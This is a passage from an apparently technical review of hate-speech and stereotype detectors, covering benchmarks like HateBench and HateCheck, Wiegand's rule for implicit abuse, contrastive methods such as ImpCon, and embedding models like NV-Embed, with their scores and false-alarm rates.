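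Detectors also do worse on real posts than on text that a language model wrote. The original HateBench study tested detectors on machine-written text about 34 identity groups. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with newer versions of some detectors. OpenAI's current moderation service had an F1 of 0.84 on the machine-written texts and 0.52 on posts written by people. Perspective API fell from 0.82 to 0.48. Part of the drop may be due to a different share of hateful texts in the two sets. Within the machine-written set, Perspective scored 0.93 on texts from GPT-3.5 and 0.61 on texts from GPT-4, which are presumably less crude. High scores on machine-written benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will do on Twitter.

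### Flagging harmless mentions of groups

A detector that flags every post mentioning a group can reach perfect recall on stereotypes. It would also do well on the main SoftHateBench score, which counts only hateful items. Some detectors come close to doing this. Paschalides and colleagues tested BART, an older model that judges whether a text implies the sentence "This text is hate speech." On three of the four datasets, its macro-F1 was exactly what a detector that flags everything would get.

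Better models make the same error less often. On HateXplain, GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. This implies that it flagged about 44% of the posts that the dataset treats as not hateful, although many of those were offensive. GPT-6 Sol flagged fewer posts. It caught 78% of the hateful ones, and 64% of the posts it flagged were hateful.

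Becker and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to label texts and compared its labels with the human labels in the original HateBench. It labeled about 18% of the harmless texts (748) as hateful and about 7% of the hateful texts (270) as harmless. It was least accurate for texts about Asian people, Black people and non-binary people, and most accurate for those about Christians.

Perspective API did particularly badly on texts about gay people in this study. It correctly flagged 87 hateful texts and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including texts by writers who said they were glad to be gay. Dixon and colleagues had described the same fault years earlier. Becker and colleagues attribute the pattern to the thresholds they set for each detector, because it disappeared when they reran the original study's results. The counts therefore don't describe how Perspective behaves at its usual settings, but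 they do show that lowering a threshold to catch more hate can cause many harmless texts about one group to be flagged while the overall score stays good.

Swear words cause similar false alarms. *Critical Perspectives* (2023) describes a test with 18 harmless comments that contained profanity, such as an excited announcement of a new job. Perspective rated all 18 toxic, and GPT-3, given a few examples, rated 83% of them toxic. Across the whole benchmark, 52% of the comments that Perspective rated toxic contained profanity, compared with 11.6% for GPT-3.

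### Single posts and artificial proportions

Nearly all of these tests present one text at a time. Röttger and colleagues excluded texts that depend on a conversation, on images or on who is speaking, partly because they wanted every text to have one clear answer. On Twitter, "they always do this" can be a stereotype about an ethnic group or a complaint about a train company, depending on the post it replies to. Many of the unexplained labels in Waseem and Hovy's dataset probably depended on a missing link or image. Benchmarks of single posts either leave such cases out or score detectors on labels that nobody could work out from the text.

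Su and colleagues tested whether their items resemble real posts by mixing 155 of them with 155 soft-hate posts from Twitter and asking annotators to tell the two apart. The annotators were right 57.1% of the time, not much better than guessing. This suggests that the items are similar in style to real posts, but the annotators saw the texts without their threads.

HateCheck has been public since 2020, so newer models may also have been trained on its texts. Paschalides and colleagues couldn't rule out that some models had. A model that has memorised part of a benchmark will score better on it than on new posts. Röttger and colleagues also warn that a good HateCheck score shows only that a detector lacks a particular weakness, not that it can handle hate speech in general.

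The benchmarks also have an artificially high proportion of hateful texts. About two-thirds of HateCheck and half of ToxiGen are hateful or toxic, whereas Founta and colleagues estimated that no more than 3% of tweets are abusive. If 50 of every 1,000 tweets about identity groups were abusive, a detector with GPT-5 mini's error rates on HateBench would catch about 46 of them, but it would also flag about 170 of the 950 harmless tweets. Only about one in five of its flags would be correct, compared with 82% on HateBench.

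## Experiments with detectors built on grammar and sentence meaning

Many false alarms in the benchmark tests came from detectors that react to a group's name. Wiegand and colleagues built a detector that classifies a sentence by what the group supposedly does, regardless of which group it names. They tested it on the collection of Twitter sentences that includes "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms".

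### A collection without easy clues

The researchers searched Twitter for the names of four groups (gay people, Jews, Muslims and women) followed by a negative verb. They kept single sentences, removed hashtags and user names, and excluded negated sentences, reports of what somebody else had said, and any sentence with a word from their lexicon of abusive words. This left 2,221 English sentences and 970 German ones. Raters labelled 1,249 (56.2%) of the English sentences and 52.2% of the German ones abusive. As a check, one of the researchers labelled 200 of the English sentences and agreed closely with the raters' majority (kappa 0.87).

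Most of the shortcuts the audits found in older datasets don't work here. The abusive and harmless sentences came from the same search, so they share a style, and all of them name a group. They contain 965 different verbs, each used about twice, and nearly every sentence has a different author. Sentiment doesn't help much either, because the harmless sentences are also negative ("Jews grieve for Orlando").

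The dataset differs mainly in its harmless examples from DynaB, an earlier dataset about identity groups that was also meant to stop classifiers from treating a group's name as evidence of abuse. Wiegand and colleagues found that more than 80% of DynaB's harmless examples about the same four groups quoted abuse, negated it or said something neutral or positive. A classifier can learn to label such sentences harmless by spotting "not" or a cheerful word, and it gets little practice with harmless sentences that say something negative.

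### The rule

The detector has three parts. The first detects whether a sentence is episodic (about a single event). The second detects whether the sentence casts the group as perpetrators, meaning people who commit illegal, criminal or evil acts, including lying and adultery. The third detects "non-conformist views", where the group likes something most people consider bad or dislikes something most people consider good. Such a view marks the group as outside the writer's community.

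The rule classifies a sentence as abusive if it is non-episodic and portrays the group either as perpetrators or as holding a non-conformist view. The table applies the rule to four of the paper's sentences, using the answers a careful reader would give at each step.

| Sentence | Single event? | Perpetrators? | Non-conformist view? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms" | No | Yes, fabricating symptoms is lying | Not needed | Abusive |
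| "Muslims dislike peace" | No | No | Yes, they dislike something good | Abusive |
| "Muslims despise terrorism" | No | No | No, they dislike something bad | Not abusive |
| "Jews damage olive trees in West Bank" | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Not abusive |

The hypothetical word-count classifier that gave "Muslims" a high weight would have flagged both sentences about Muslims. The rule separates them because it compares the verb with its object. It can also separate some complaints about discrimination from discriminatory statements, which a ban on negative generics would not do. One of the paper's harmless examples says that Jews suffer from ethnic cleansing. Suffering from something is a negative relation to it, and ethnic cleansing is bad, so the rule treats the sentence as harmless.

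The olive tree example shows the drawback of exempting events. The rule lets through a false or slanted report of something a group did on one occasion, however harmful the report is. Wiegand and colleagues accept this on the grounds that reports of single events are less likely to be abusive. Exempting events also keeps the rule from addressing Saul's point about anecdotes, which stereotype a group by describing one person.

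### How the three parts work

An existing tool for spotting episodic sentences had learned from Wikipedia and other text to associate events with the past tense. It reached a macro-F1 of only 53.0 on the new collection, probably because headlines on Twitter use the present tense ("Israel strikes Iranian targets inside of Syria"). The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 1,000 tweets from news feeds and 1,000 implied statements, in which Social Bias Frames annotators had spelled out a post's stereotype. The fine-tuned model scored 76.9 against human judgments of which sentences were episodic.

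All of RoBERTa's non-episodic training examples were stereotypes, so it may have learned to recognise stereotypes as well as habits. The researchers worried about such shortcuts, so they also trained a logistic regression on a few general clues. A specific time, a named person or a place suggests an event, while a phrase like "all the time" suggests a habit. This model did almost as well at recognising events (76.6), so the distinction doesn't depend on having seen stereotypes. But the final rule uses RoBERTa, and some of the rule's success at finding abuse may come from the stereotypes in RoBERTa's training data.

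The perpetrator part of the detector looks for a group as the subject of any of 491 verbs. To build the list, the researchers took 500 negative verbs and asked five crowdworkers per verb to use it in a simple sentence in which members of an invented people did something criminal or evil. This doesn't work sensibly with verbs like "grieve" or "dread". The 165 verbs for which most of the five managed it went on the list. In 96% of these sentences, the perpetrator was the subject of the verb. To cover more verbs, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the 500 answers and applied it to 1,700 negative verbs. It represented each verb by numbers that reflect which words it tends to appear near, so verbs used in similar ways got similar predictions.

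This part scored 70.5 against human judgments, about ten points better than an existing tool for working out who did what in a sentence. Its obvious weakness is that it matches verbs from a list regardless of their objects. If "destroy" is on the list, the rule will flag "Women destroy stereotypes".

To find non-conformist views, the detector needs two facts about a sentence. The first is whether the object is something people generally like, which a ready-made sentiment classifier for tweets judges from the object phrase alone. The second is whether the verb expresses a good or bad attitude towards the object. "Glorify" is positive and "abhor" is negative, although a sentiment classifier would probably rate a whole sentence about glorifying violence as negative. Existing lexicons covered only about 40% of the verbs, so the researchers made a new one in the same way as the perpetrator list,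 by asking people about 500 verbs and extending their answers to the others. The new lexicon scored 71.6, compared with about 64 for the existing ones.

To simplify processing, the researchers counted neutral objects as positive. They report that neutral objects followed the same pattern in their data, but this choice must cause some false alarms. For example, the rule as designed would flag "Women dislike olives" because the sentence is non-episodic and combines a negative verb with a neutral object.

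### Scores and counts

Neither the rule nor the classifiers it was compared with were trained on the new collection, so this is a cross-dataset test. The classifiers were Perspective API and several versions of RoBERTa, each fine-tuned on a different existing dataset. The counts in the table are each detector's published recall multiplied by the number of sentences in each class.

| Detector | Macro-F1 | Abusive sentences caught (of 1,249) | Harmless sentences flagged (of 972) |
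|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets | 53.3 | 276 | 166 |
| Trained on Founta's tweets | 59.4 | 767 | 423 |
| Trained on Social Bias Frames | 62.0 | 1,129 | 718 |
| Perspective API | 62.2 | 816 | 398 |
| Trained on Latent Hatred | 62.9 | 722 | 318 |
| Trained on DynaB | 65.8 | 1,224 | 781 |
| The rule | 71.9 | 949 | 313 |
| The rule combined with DynaB | 73.8 | 935 | 262 |
| The rule with human answers | 77.7 | 988 | 228 |
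| One human rater | 81.8 | 1,067 | 216 |

The rule caught about 130 more abusive sentences than Perspective API and wrongly flagged about 85 fewer harmless ones. DynaB was the best of the existing training sets, but the classifier trained on it flagged about 80% of the harmless sentences, so its 98% recall means little. The classifier trained on Social Bias Frames was nearly as indiscriminate, as the audit of that corpus would suggest. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets instead missed more than three-quarters of the abuse.

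The combined detector flags a sentence only if both the rule and the DynaB classifier flag it. Because the DynaB classifier flags almost all abuse, the combination loses only about 14 correct flags, and it removes about 50 wrong ones. It still wrongly flags more than a quarter of the harmless sentences. That error rate might be acceptable for choosing which posts a moderator should read, but not for removing posts automatically.

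Each part of the rule can also be used alone as a detector. Flagging every sentence that casts the group as perpetrators gives a macro-F1 of 62.0, and flagging every non-conformist view gives 62.5. Flagging everything non-episodic gives 67.7, which beats both other parts and every classifier trained on an existing dataset. This seems to strongly support the idea that generics are what those classifiers miss.

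However, the sampling makes the non-episodic test look better than it would on ordinary tweets. Every sentence in the collection already contains a group and a negative verb, so any non-episodic sentence is a negative generic about a group. On a wider sample, the test would also flag "Muslims pray in the direction of Mecca" and most other general statements about groups, so the other two parts would matter much more than the difference between 67.7 and 71.9 suggests.

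The rule did about equally well for all four groups, with scores from 70.6 for gay people to 72.5 for Muslims. That is unusual, since several detectors in the benchmark tests did much worse on women than on other groups. The rule relies on a list of verbs, which is the same for every group.

### The German sentences and what they suggest about training data

The researchers rebuilt the three parts with German resources for the German sentences. The rule scored 70.6, compared with 63.9 for the better of two transformers trained on existing German datasets. The rule probably transfers between languages because the distinctions between events and habits and between good and bad behaviour aren't particular to English.

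A multilingual transformer fine-tuned on the 2,221 English sentences, with no German training examples, scored 80.9 on the German ones. That was ten points above the rule and not far below a single human rater (87.8).

A transformer can learn to recognise negative generics from a couple of thousand well-chosen sentences, without explicit information about perpetrators or non-conformist views. This suggests that the main problem with the older classifiers was their training data, as the audits implied. However, the English and German sentences came from the same search pattern and concern the same four groups, so the result may not hold for sentences built in other ways.

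### Facts, opinions and beliefs

The researchers also ran the rule with human answers to all three questions instead of the software's. Its score rose from 71.9 to 77.7, still about four points below a single human rater's. Better software for each part would not have been enough to match the rater, because some sentences don't fit the rule.

Some of these sentences can be read as either fact or opinion. "Muslims suppress Christian life in Iraq" could summarise a report on religious persecution or express a prejudice, and raters would object only to the prejudice. "Women overuse makeup" has the same problem. Neither the rule nor a reader who sees only the sentence can tell which reading is meant.

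In other cases, readers disagree about what is good. An atheist might read "Muslims surrender to God's will" as an insult, while a believer might read it as praise. How "Women unmake patriarchy" sounds also depends on what the reader thinks of feminism. Wiegand and colleagues concede that a single correct label may not be appropriate for such sentences. A platform still has to decide whether to remove them, and a rule based on common values will tend to favour whatever the majority values.

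### Sentences of other shapes

"Women can't drive in the rain" could not have entered the collection, because it contains a negation and "drive" isn't a negative verb. The rule would probably miss it too, because the sentence states a lack of ability, which neither the perpetrator list nor the attitude lexicon covers.

Before collecting the tweets, the researchers checked how common their pattern was by reading 200 abusive sentences from Social Bias Frames and 200 from Waseem and Hovy's dataset. The group performed the action in 80% and 84% of them, respectively. The predicate was a verb in 70% of both samples, and an adjective or noun in the rest. Of the verbs, 79% and 92% were negative. Multiplying these figures suggests that the most common pattern, a group followed by a negative verb, covers only about 44% of the abusive sentences in Social Bias Frames and 54% in Waseem and Hovy's dataset.

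Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, tested whether classifiers trained on this pattern can recognise others. They trained three standard types of pre-transformer classifier on the English sentences, then tested them on held-out sentences from the same collection and on 798 AbuseEval tweets that the dataset's makers had labelled as implicit abuse. The scores are macro-F1.

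| Classifier | Same collection | AbuseEval tweets | AbuseEval, abuse of the same four groups | AbuseEval, after training on some of its tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 74.3 | 53.2 | 58.3 | 64.5 |
| Random forest | 70.6 | 51.3 | 52.4 | 71.2 |
| Naive Bayes | 73.6 | 58.6 | 65.3 | 71.4 |

Random guessing would score about 50, so two of the three classifiers learned almost nothing that carried over. Scores recovered somewhat when the researchers counted only abuse of the four groups in the training data, so the new groups explain only part of the drop. Adding a fifth of the AbuseEval tweets to the training data returned two of the classifiers to roughly their original scores. The researchers conclude that the search pattern had biased the 2022 collection.

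The pattern probably hurt performance, but the experiment can't show how much, because the two sets of tweets differ in other ways. The AbuseEval tweets were all supposed to be abusive, so the classifiers had to separate abuse of groups from other abuse rather than from harmless remarks. The researchers noticed this and replaced the other abuse with 403 harmless tweets. That raised the naive Bayes score by about one point and lowered the scores of the other two classifiers, so the choice of negative examples was not the main problem.

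The definition of a group also changed. *Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025) describes how the test tweets were labelled, and it counts political parties, movements and professions as identity groups. Most of the tweets it quotes are about liberals, conservatives and similar targets. An insult to Democrats is rather unlike "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms", and many platforms would not treat such an insult as hate speech.

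The test labels were also shaky. The five annotators reached a kappa of only 0.54, and the tweets they disagreed about most were often replies to something the annotators couldn't see. In one, the writer congratulates someone on good gun control, which might be a joke about marksmanship or a jibe at a political group. But the annotators could usually identify the target easily, because 350 of the 395 tweets that abused a group named it openly.

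A better test would use other sentence patterns about the same four groups, labeled by the same kind of raters. Nobody has run the rule itself on the AbuseEval tweets either. It would probably miss many of them because it looks for particular verbs, but it might avoid some of the false alarms.

### Groups shown as odd

The 2022 rule also can't catch sentences that contain nothing negative. Wiegand and Ruppenhofer built a detector for one kind of these sentences, generics that make a group look odd, such as the one about sprinkling flour over the garden.

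The researchers didn't want to ask anyone to invent slanders about real groups, so they had crowdworkers write sentences about an unspecified "they" whose behaviour departs from Western norms. For each one, a researcher wrote a similar sentence about normal behaviour. "They wash clothing by hand", for instance, became "They wash clothing in washing machines". The researchers also replaced sentences whose wording gave away whether the behaviour was normal. In the first version of the dataset, "rarely" mostly appeared in sentences about normal behaviour, because adding it quickly turns an odd habit into an ordinary one. After the changes, a word-count classifier scored 48.8, no better than guessing.

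The final set had 901 odd sentences and 804 ordinary ones. The researchers replaced "they" with the names of seven groups and asked members of each group whether the result was abusive. On average, the answers matched the odd or ordinary label in 85.7% of cases, from 82.3% for women to 90.9% for Jews. Even flattering odd sentences caused offence, such as the claim that Jews solve a Rubik's cube in under ten seconds. Wiegand and Ruppenhofer suggest that people object more to the false generalisation than to the habit described.

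A test of the idea on real posts used 1,028 sentences from Twitter in which a group's name came before an adverb such as "typically" or "rarely". Members of the groups labelled 555 of them abusive. The match between oddness and abuse was weaker in this test, at 75.9%, mainly because real tweets contain more familiar stereotypes. For example, "Women usually prepare the food" is abusive precisely because it describes something many people consider normal.

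Their detector first asks GPT-4 whether the behaviour in a sentence is common in Western society. It then gives the sentence and GPT-4's answer to a transformer fine-tuned on the sentences about "they". The transformer corrects a fault in GPT-4's answers to negated sentences. For example, given "They do not wear rollerblades everywhere", GPT-4 replied that no, wearing rollerblades everywhere is not common. Reading only the "no" would wrongly mark the sentence as odd, but the transformer can use the full reply to work out what the "no" refers to. The detector scored 93.3 at recognising odd behaviour, compared with 85.8 for GPT-4 alone and 94.2 for one human rater.

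The table shows macro-F1 for detecting abuse, which is the harder task.

| Detector | Constructed sentences | Twitter sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on ToxiGen | 58.3 | 60.8 |
| Perspective API | 62.9 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4 alone | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| Transformer with GPT-4's answers | 79.6 | 75.1 |
| One human rater | 82.5 | 82.6 |

The best detector's score on Twitter is about as good as this approach can get. If oddness matches abuse in only 76% of the Twitter sentences, even a perfect detector of oddness would be wrong about the other 24%. To do better, a detector would also have to recognise familiar stereotypes.

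The detector tended to flag true statements about religious practice, such as "Muslims pray at dawn", because the practice is uncommon in Western society as a whole. Wiegand and Ruppenhofer found 85 such harmless sentences in the Twitter set. Their best detector classified 63.5% of them correctly, compared with 57.7% for GPT-4 alone and 89.4% for a human rater. Many of the people who post such sentences are presumably Muslims or Jews describing their own lives, so a platform that removed the posts it flagged would be removing posts by the people it was trying to protect.

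This detector could run alongside the 2022 rule, and Wiegand and Ruppenhofer imagine a set of specialised detectors that each handle one kind of abuse. But neither this detector nor the rule would flag "Women make good cooks", which contains no crime, no hostile attitude and nothing odd. Each added detector also brings its own false alarms, and nobody has measured how many a full set would produce.

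### Putting the rule's questions to a language model

By 2025, large language models could answer the rule's three questions without verb lists. In *Revisiting Implicitly Abusive Language Detection*, Jaremko, Gromann and Wiegand (2025) reran the rule on the same English sentences with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, an open model from Meta. They also asked the models, yes or no, whether each sentence was hateful. Some prompts included ten worked examples.

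| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Rule, answers from GPT-3.5 without examples | 59.6 |
| Rule, original word lists and classifiers | 71.9 |
| Rule, answers from people | 77.7 |
| Rule, answers from GPT-4 without examples | 82.8 |
| Rule, answers from Llama 3 with examples | 84.8 |
| Rule, answers from GPT-4 with examples | 86.2 |
| GPT-4 with examples, asked whether the sentence is hateful | 86.3 |

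The rule did better with GPT-4's answers than with people's. Jaremko and colleagues take this as a sign that language models can annotate such features better than people can. But the prompt about non-conformist views asks whether the author thinks the group is non-conformist, which is close to asking whether the author is hostile to it, so GPT-4's impression of the whole sentence may have affected its answers about the parts. If so, the high score comes from GPT-4's ability to recognise abuse, and the rule contributes little.

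The last row supports this reading, because GPT-4 did just as well without the rule. The comparison slightly favors the prompt without the rule, since "hateful" was the best of five words the researchers tried. With "offensive", "insulting", "toxic" or "abusive", GPT-4 scored between 82.4 and 84.8, and the average for all five was about 84.2. The rule might therefore add a point or two, but the researchers ran each prompt only once, so a difference that small could be chance. A classifier that combined GPT-4's answers to all the questions, including the rule's three, reached 86.9.

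All of the better scores are above the 81.8 of a single human rater, but Jaremko and colleagues describe the models' performance only as near-human. The collection is public, so they also considered whether the models had seen the sentences during training. They thought this unlikely because the scores would then have been even higher.

For sentences in which a group is the subject of a negative verb, a good language model has made the hand-built parts obsolete. The one advantage a rule still has for moderation is that it shows why a post was flagged. If a rule flags a post for presenting lying as a habit of women, the moderator and the person who wrote it can both check whether it does. This makes the decision easier to appeal than a "yes" from GPT-4 with no explanation.

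### Scoring the form of a sentence

Görge and colleagues give language models a narrower task. The model fills in a checklist of linguistic signs of stereotyping, based on the framework that treats stereotypes as a general label joined to a lasting trait. It identifies, for example, whether a sentence names a group or an individual, whether the label is a noun, and whether the behaviour is a single event or an enduring trait. The researchers left questions about harm out of the checklist to reduce the influence of the model's own biases.

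Two people filled in the checklist for 100 stereotypes about race or gender from CrowS-Pairs, a collection written by crowdworkers, and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.96). GPT-4 matched their final answers 83% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 matched them 81% of the time. Smaller models did worse. All the models were better at classifying the label than the behaviour. They often rated the tone of the whole sentence when the question was about the label alone. The same sort of influence from the rest of the sentence may have helped GPT-4 with the 2022 rule.

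The researchers then used linear regression to turn the checklist into a score for the strength of the stereotype. The regression found the weights for the signs that best reproduced scores from an earlier study, in which people had ranked the same sentences. Whether the label covers the whole group mattered most, followed by the connotation of the label and the generality of the behaviour. One sign, the presence of words that mark behaviour as typical or exceptional, had a weight opposite to what the theory predicts. The researchers dropped it because few of the sentences contained such words. The remaining weights all agreed with the theory, but this is weaker evidence for the theory because the one exception had been removed.

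On 483 further stereotypes, the formula's scores differed from the human ones by 0.07 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most scores lay between 0.3 and 0.7, and if they were spread evenly over that range, guessing 0.5 every time would be off by 0.10 on average. The form of a sentence therefore helps predict how strong a stereotype people see in it, but not by a great deal.

A sentence claiming that Black people don't get into nature very much has the same form as one claiming that they will steal anything, so both score 0.629, while people gave them 0.608 and 0.680. The human scores aren't a perfect standard either, since people gave only 0.537 to a sentence calling all Black people thugs, which is hard to explain.

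This study included only stereotypes, so it measured how strong a stereotype is, not whether a sentence is one. "Muslims pray in the direction of Mecca" would probably also get a high score, because it names a whole group and describes a lasting habit. The checklist is therefore unsuitable as an abuse detector by itself. It could be useful for finding generics, but a second step would have to separate the harmful ones from the harmless.

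Two later projects use similar criteria outside Twitter. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.1 to look for generalising language in chatbot answers. Human checkers accepted only 71% of its positive labels, compared with at least 98% of its negative ones, so the model still makes mistakes in spotting generalisations, even before anyone judges whether they are harmful. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) used the linguistic signs to filter stereotypes out of text for fine-tuning language models. The filtering reduced the stereotypes in the text, but models fine-tuned on the cleaned text did not consistently do better on tests of bias.

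## Experiments with implied meanings and large language models

Many posts convey a stereotype without containing a generic, so a detector that looks for the grammar of generics will miss them. "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" attributes no trait to women, yet most listeners infer that the speaker considers women less qualified. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) uses this sentence to introduce a corpus in which annotators wrote out the stereotype behind each offensive post. The implied statement here is "women are less qualified". Later researchers have trained detectors on such statements or had a language model write out the implied meaning.

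### Writing out the stereotype

Three crowdworkers in the United States or Canada judged each post. Workers who thought that a post might be offensive and that it referred to a group named the group and wrote two to four stereotypes, each with the group followed by an adjective or a verb. The implied statements are therefore generics themselves. The corpus has about 32,000 distinct statements about 1,414 groups. Since 82% of the workers were white, it probably best covers the stereotypes that white North Americans recognise.

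The researchers then fine-tuned GPT and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019, to judge a post and write its implied statement. GPT-2 caught 70% of the offensive posts in the test set, and 90% of the posts it flagged were offensive. It was much worse at writing the statements. For a tweet about Hamas winning an election in Gaza, one of the annotators' statements was that Muslims are authoritarian, but the model wrote that Muslims are terrorists, which is a common stereotype about the group but not the one in the tweet. Its statements were right mainly when the post already used similar words, and a detector needs the least help with those posts.

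In another case, the model found no stereotype in a post whose writer says all-female casts bother them but they had never noticed the hundreds of films without a female character. The annotators had written that the post implied women aren't good actors. But the post looks like a joke mocking people who complain about female casts, and if so, the model gave the better answer.

Sap and colleagues didn't compare their model with one trained only on the offensive and inoffensive labels, so their experiment can't show whether training on implied statements improves detection.

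### Contrastive training

Kim, Park and Han (2022) ran that comparison in *Generalizable Implicit Hate Speech Detection using Contrastive Learning*. They used the implied statements from Social Bias Frames and those that ElSherief and colleagues had collected for the hateful tweets in Latent Hatred. Many differently worded posts share one implied statement, and the researchers designed their method, ImpCon, to make BERT represent such posts similarly.

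1. BERT converts each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, which the program scales to length 1. The dot product of two vectors then measures how similar they are, from −1 to 1.
2. The program takes a batch of *N* posts and gives each one a partner. The partner of a hateful post is its implied statement. The partner of a harmless post is a copy with some words replaced by synonyms.
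3. For each of the 2*N* texts, the program computes a contrastive loss, −ln(e^(*p*/τ) / Σ e^(*s*/τ)). Here *p* is the text's similarity to its partner, the sum runs over its similarities *s* to all the other texts in the batch, partner included, and τ is a constant between 0.1 and 0.5.
4. The program adds this to the usual penalty for wrong labels, in a fixed proportion, and adjusts BERT to reduce the total.

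As an invented example, suppose that a batch contains two posts and their partners, and that τ is 0.5. If the first post has a similarity of 0.6 to its implied statement and 0.2 to each of the other two texts, the fraction is 0.53 and the loss is 0.64. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9 and lowers the others to zero, the fraction rises to 0.75 and the loss falls to 0.29. Training therefore pulls a post towards its implied statement and pushes it away from everything else in the batch, unfortunately including any other post that implies the same stereotype.

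Once trained, the detector doesn't need implied statements, so it takes no more computation per post than ordinary BERT. The table shows macro-F1 with and without ImpCon for BERT (2018) and HateBERT, a 2021 version trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities. DynaHate consists of texts that people wrote to fool a classifier.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | BERT with ImpCon | HateBERT | HateBERT with ImpCon |
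|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred | Latent Hatred | 77.7 | 78.0 | 76.4 | 77.4 |
| Latent Hatred | Social Bias Frames | 56.8 | 60.7 | 58.7 | 63.5 |
| Latent Hatred | DynaHate | 53.1 | 57.9 | 54.7 | 59.4 |
| Social Bias Frames | Social Bias Frames | 83.8 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 84.8 |
| Social Bias Frames | Latent Hatred | 59.6 | 61.4 | 58.7 | 59.9 |
| Social Bias Frames | DynaHate | 60.3 | 61.2 | 59.8 | 60.6 |

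ImpCon hardly changed scores on the training corpus, but it improved them in every cross-dataset test. For BERT trained on Latent Hatred, it closed about a fifth of the gap between scores on the training corpus and scores on other datasets. The implied statements seem to be responsible, because training models to represent all posts with the same label similarly didn't reliably help, and using only copies of posts with synonyms swapped in gave BERT just 1.3 and 1.5 points. The gains were smaller after training on Social Bias Frames, perhaps because many offensive posts there, such as personal insults, have no implied statement.

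Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. When Kim and colleagues tested BERT trained on Latent Hatred on posts from Social Bias Frames, ImpCon cut the share of harmless posts the model flagged from about 35% to 26%, but raised the share of offensive posts it caught only from 47% to 49%. They suspect that many of the misses concern groups that rarely appear in the training data. One example is a joke about anorexic people; the word "anorexic" never appears in the training tweets. Similarly, in the rating experiments, a transformer trained on four groups did worse on a fifth.

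### Later variants and larger models

ImpCon depends on annotators who write out implied statements, so later researchers looked for other ways to choose which texts to pull together. *ConPrompt* (Kim, Park and colleagues) trained BERT on machine-written statements, pulling each one towards the examples in the prompt that produced it. *SharedCon* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues) automatically grouped posts with similar meanings and pulled each group together, which avoids ImpCon's problem of separating posts with the same message. *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced LAHN, a method that concentrates on "hard negatives", texts that are difficult to distinguish but should be kept apart. *Learn from Failure* (Jiang, 2025) used a model's errors to find posts where it relied on misleading cues, and trained on those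 posts.

*AmpleHate* (Lee, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) does not use contrastive training. It is based on the idea that people first identify whom a post is about and then work out how the rest of the post relates to that target. The method does the same with attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs each word against the others, and adds the result to the model's representation of the sentence. In principle, this suits generic stereotypes well, since they pair a group with a trait. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) still includes HateBERT, ConPrompt and AmpleHate among the baselines for its new detector.

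A different approach is to start from a better model. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, used embedding models, which convert a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The largest, NV-Embed, has 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and is based on Mistral 7B, a language model from 2023. Its developers had already trained it contrastively on general text. The researchers added a small classifier and trained it on tweets from Latent Hatred, either leaving NV-Embed unchanged or fine-tuning it as well. They also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a general language model from 2025, with a classifier on the same tweets.

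The next table gives macro-F1 scores for detectors trained on Latent Hatred. The contrastive methods use BERT. Some combinations have no published score.

| Detector | Latent Hatred | Social Bias Frames | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImpCon | 78.0 | 60.7 | 57.9 | – |
| ConPrompt | 77.8 | 67.9 | 59.3 | – |
| LAHN | 78.6 | 62.0 | 56.1 | 62.9 |
| SharedCon | 78.5 | 65.2 | 59.5 | – |
| *Learn from Failure* | 78.4 | 65.3 | 62.7 | – |
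| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 77.0 | 64.0 | 56.7 | 71.4 |
| NV-Embed, frozen | 79.8 | 72.7 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| NV-Embed, fine-tuned | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |

Scores on the training corpus differ by only about four points, so they barely help in choosing between these methods. On unseen data, the frozen NV-Embed beat every contrastive method, although only the small classifier on top of it was trained on hate speech. Fine-tuning added 1.4 points on Latent Hatred and between 4 and 8 on the other three datasets. Size alone doesn't explain the result, because Qwen3 is slightly larger and did much worse. Prior training to place similar meanings close together seems to matter more.

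Differences of a few points between the contrastive methods deserve little weight. When ImpCon was rerun for the LAHN paper, it scored 54.6 on Social Bias Frames instead of the published 60.7, which is below the 56.8 that plain BERT scored in the original experiment. NV-Embed's lead is too large to be explained by this kind of variation, but Cheremetiev and colleagues could only check whether its training data included test data by reading its documentation.

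The fine-tuned NV-Embed also handles simple generics poorly. Cheremetiev and colleagues gave it short invented sentences and recorded the probability of hate it assigned to each. The insult "Muslims are stupid" got 0.68, almost the same as the boast "Muslims are superior" at 0.71. The same insult got 0.69 when it was about Jews, 0.53 about white people and 0.41 about "they". On real tweets, the classifier often flagged harmless remarks about immigration or Jewish people. Despite its size, the model apparently still reacts to the names of groups.

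Embedding models are cheap to run compared with a large language model. On one Nvidia H100 processor, NV-Embed handled 184 texts per second, while E5, the smallest embedding model in the study, handled 1,225. If posts arrived evenly, a platform with 100 million posts a day would need about seven of these processors for NV-Embed and one for E5. Checking the same posts with GPT-6 Sol would cost about $118,000 a day at the price in the October 2026 comparison of decision models. But E5 scored only 58.9 on DynaHate and 71.3 on ToxiGen, so it loses most of the advantage on unseen data.

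### Background knowledge for each post

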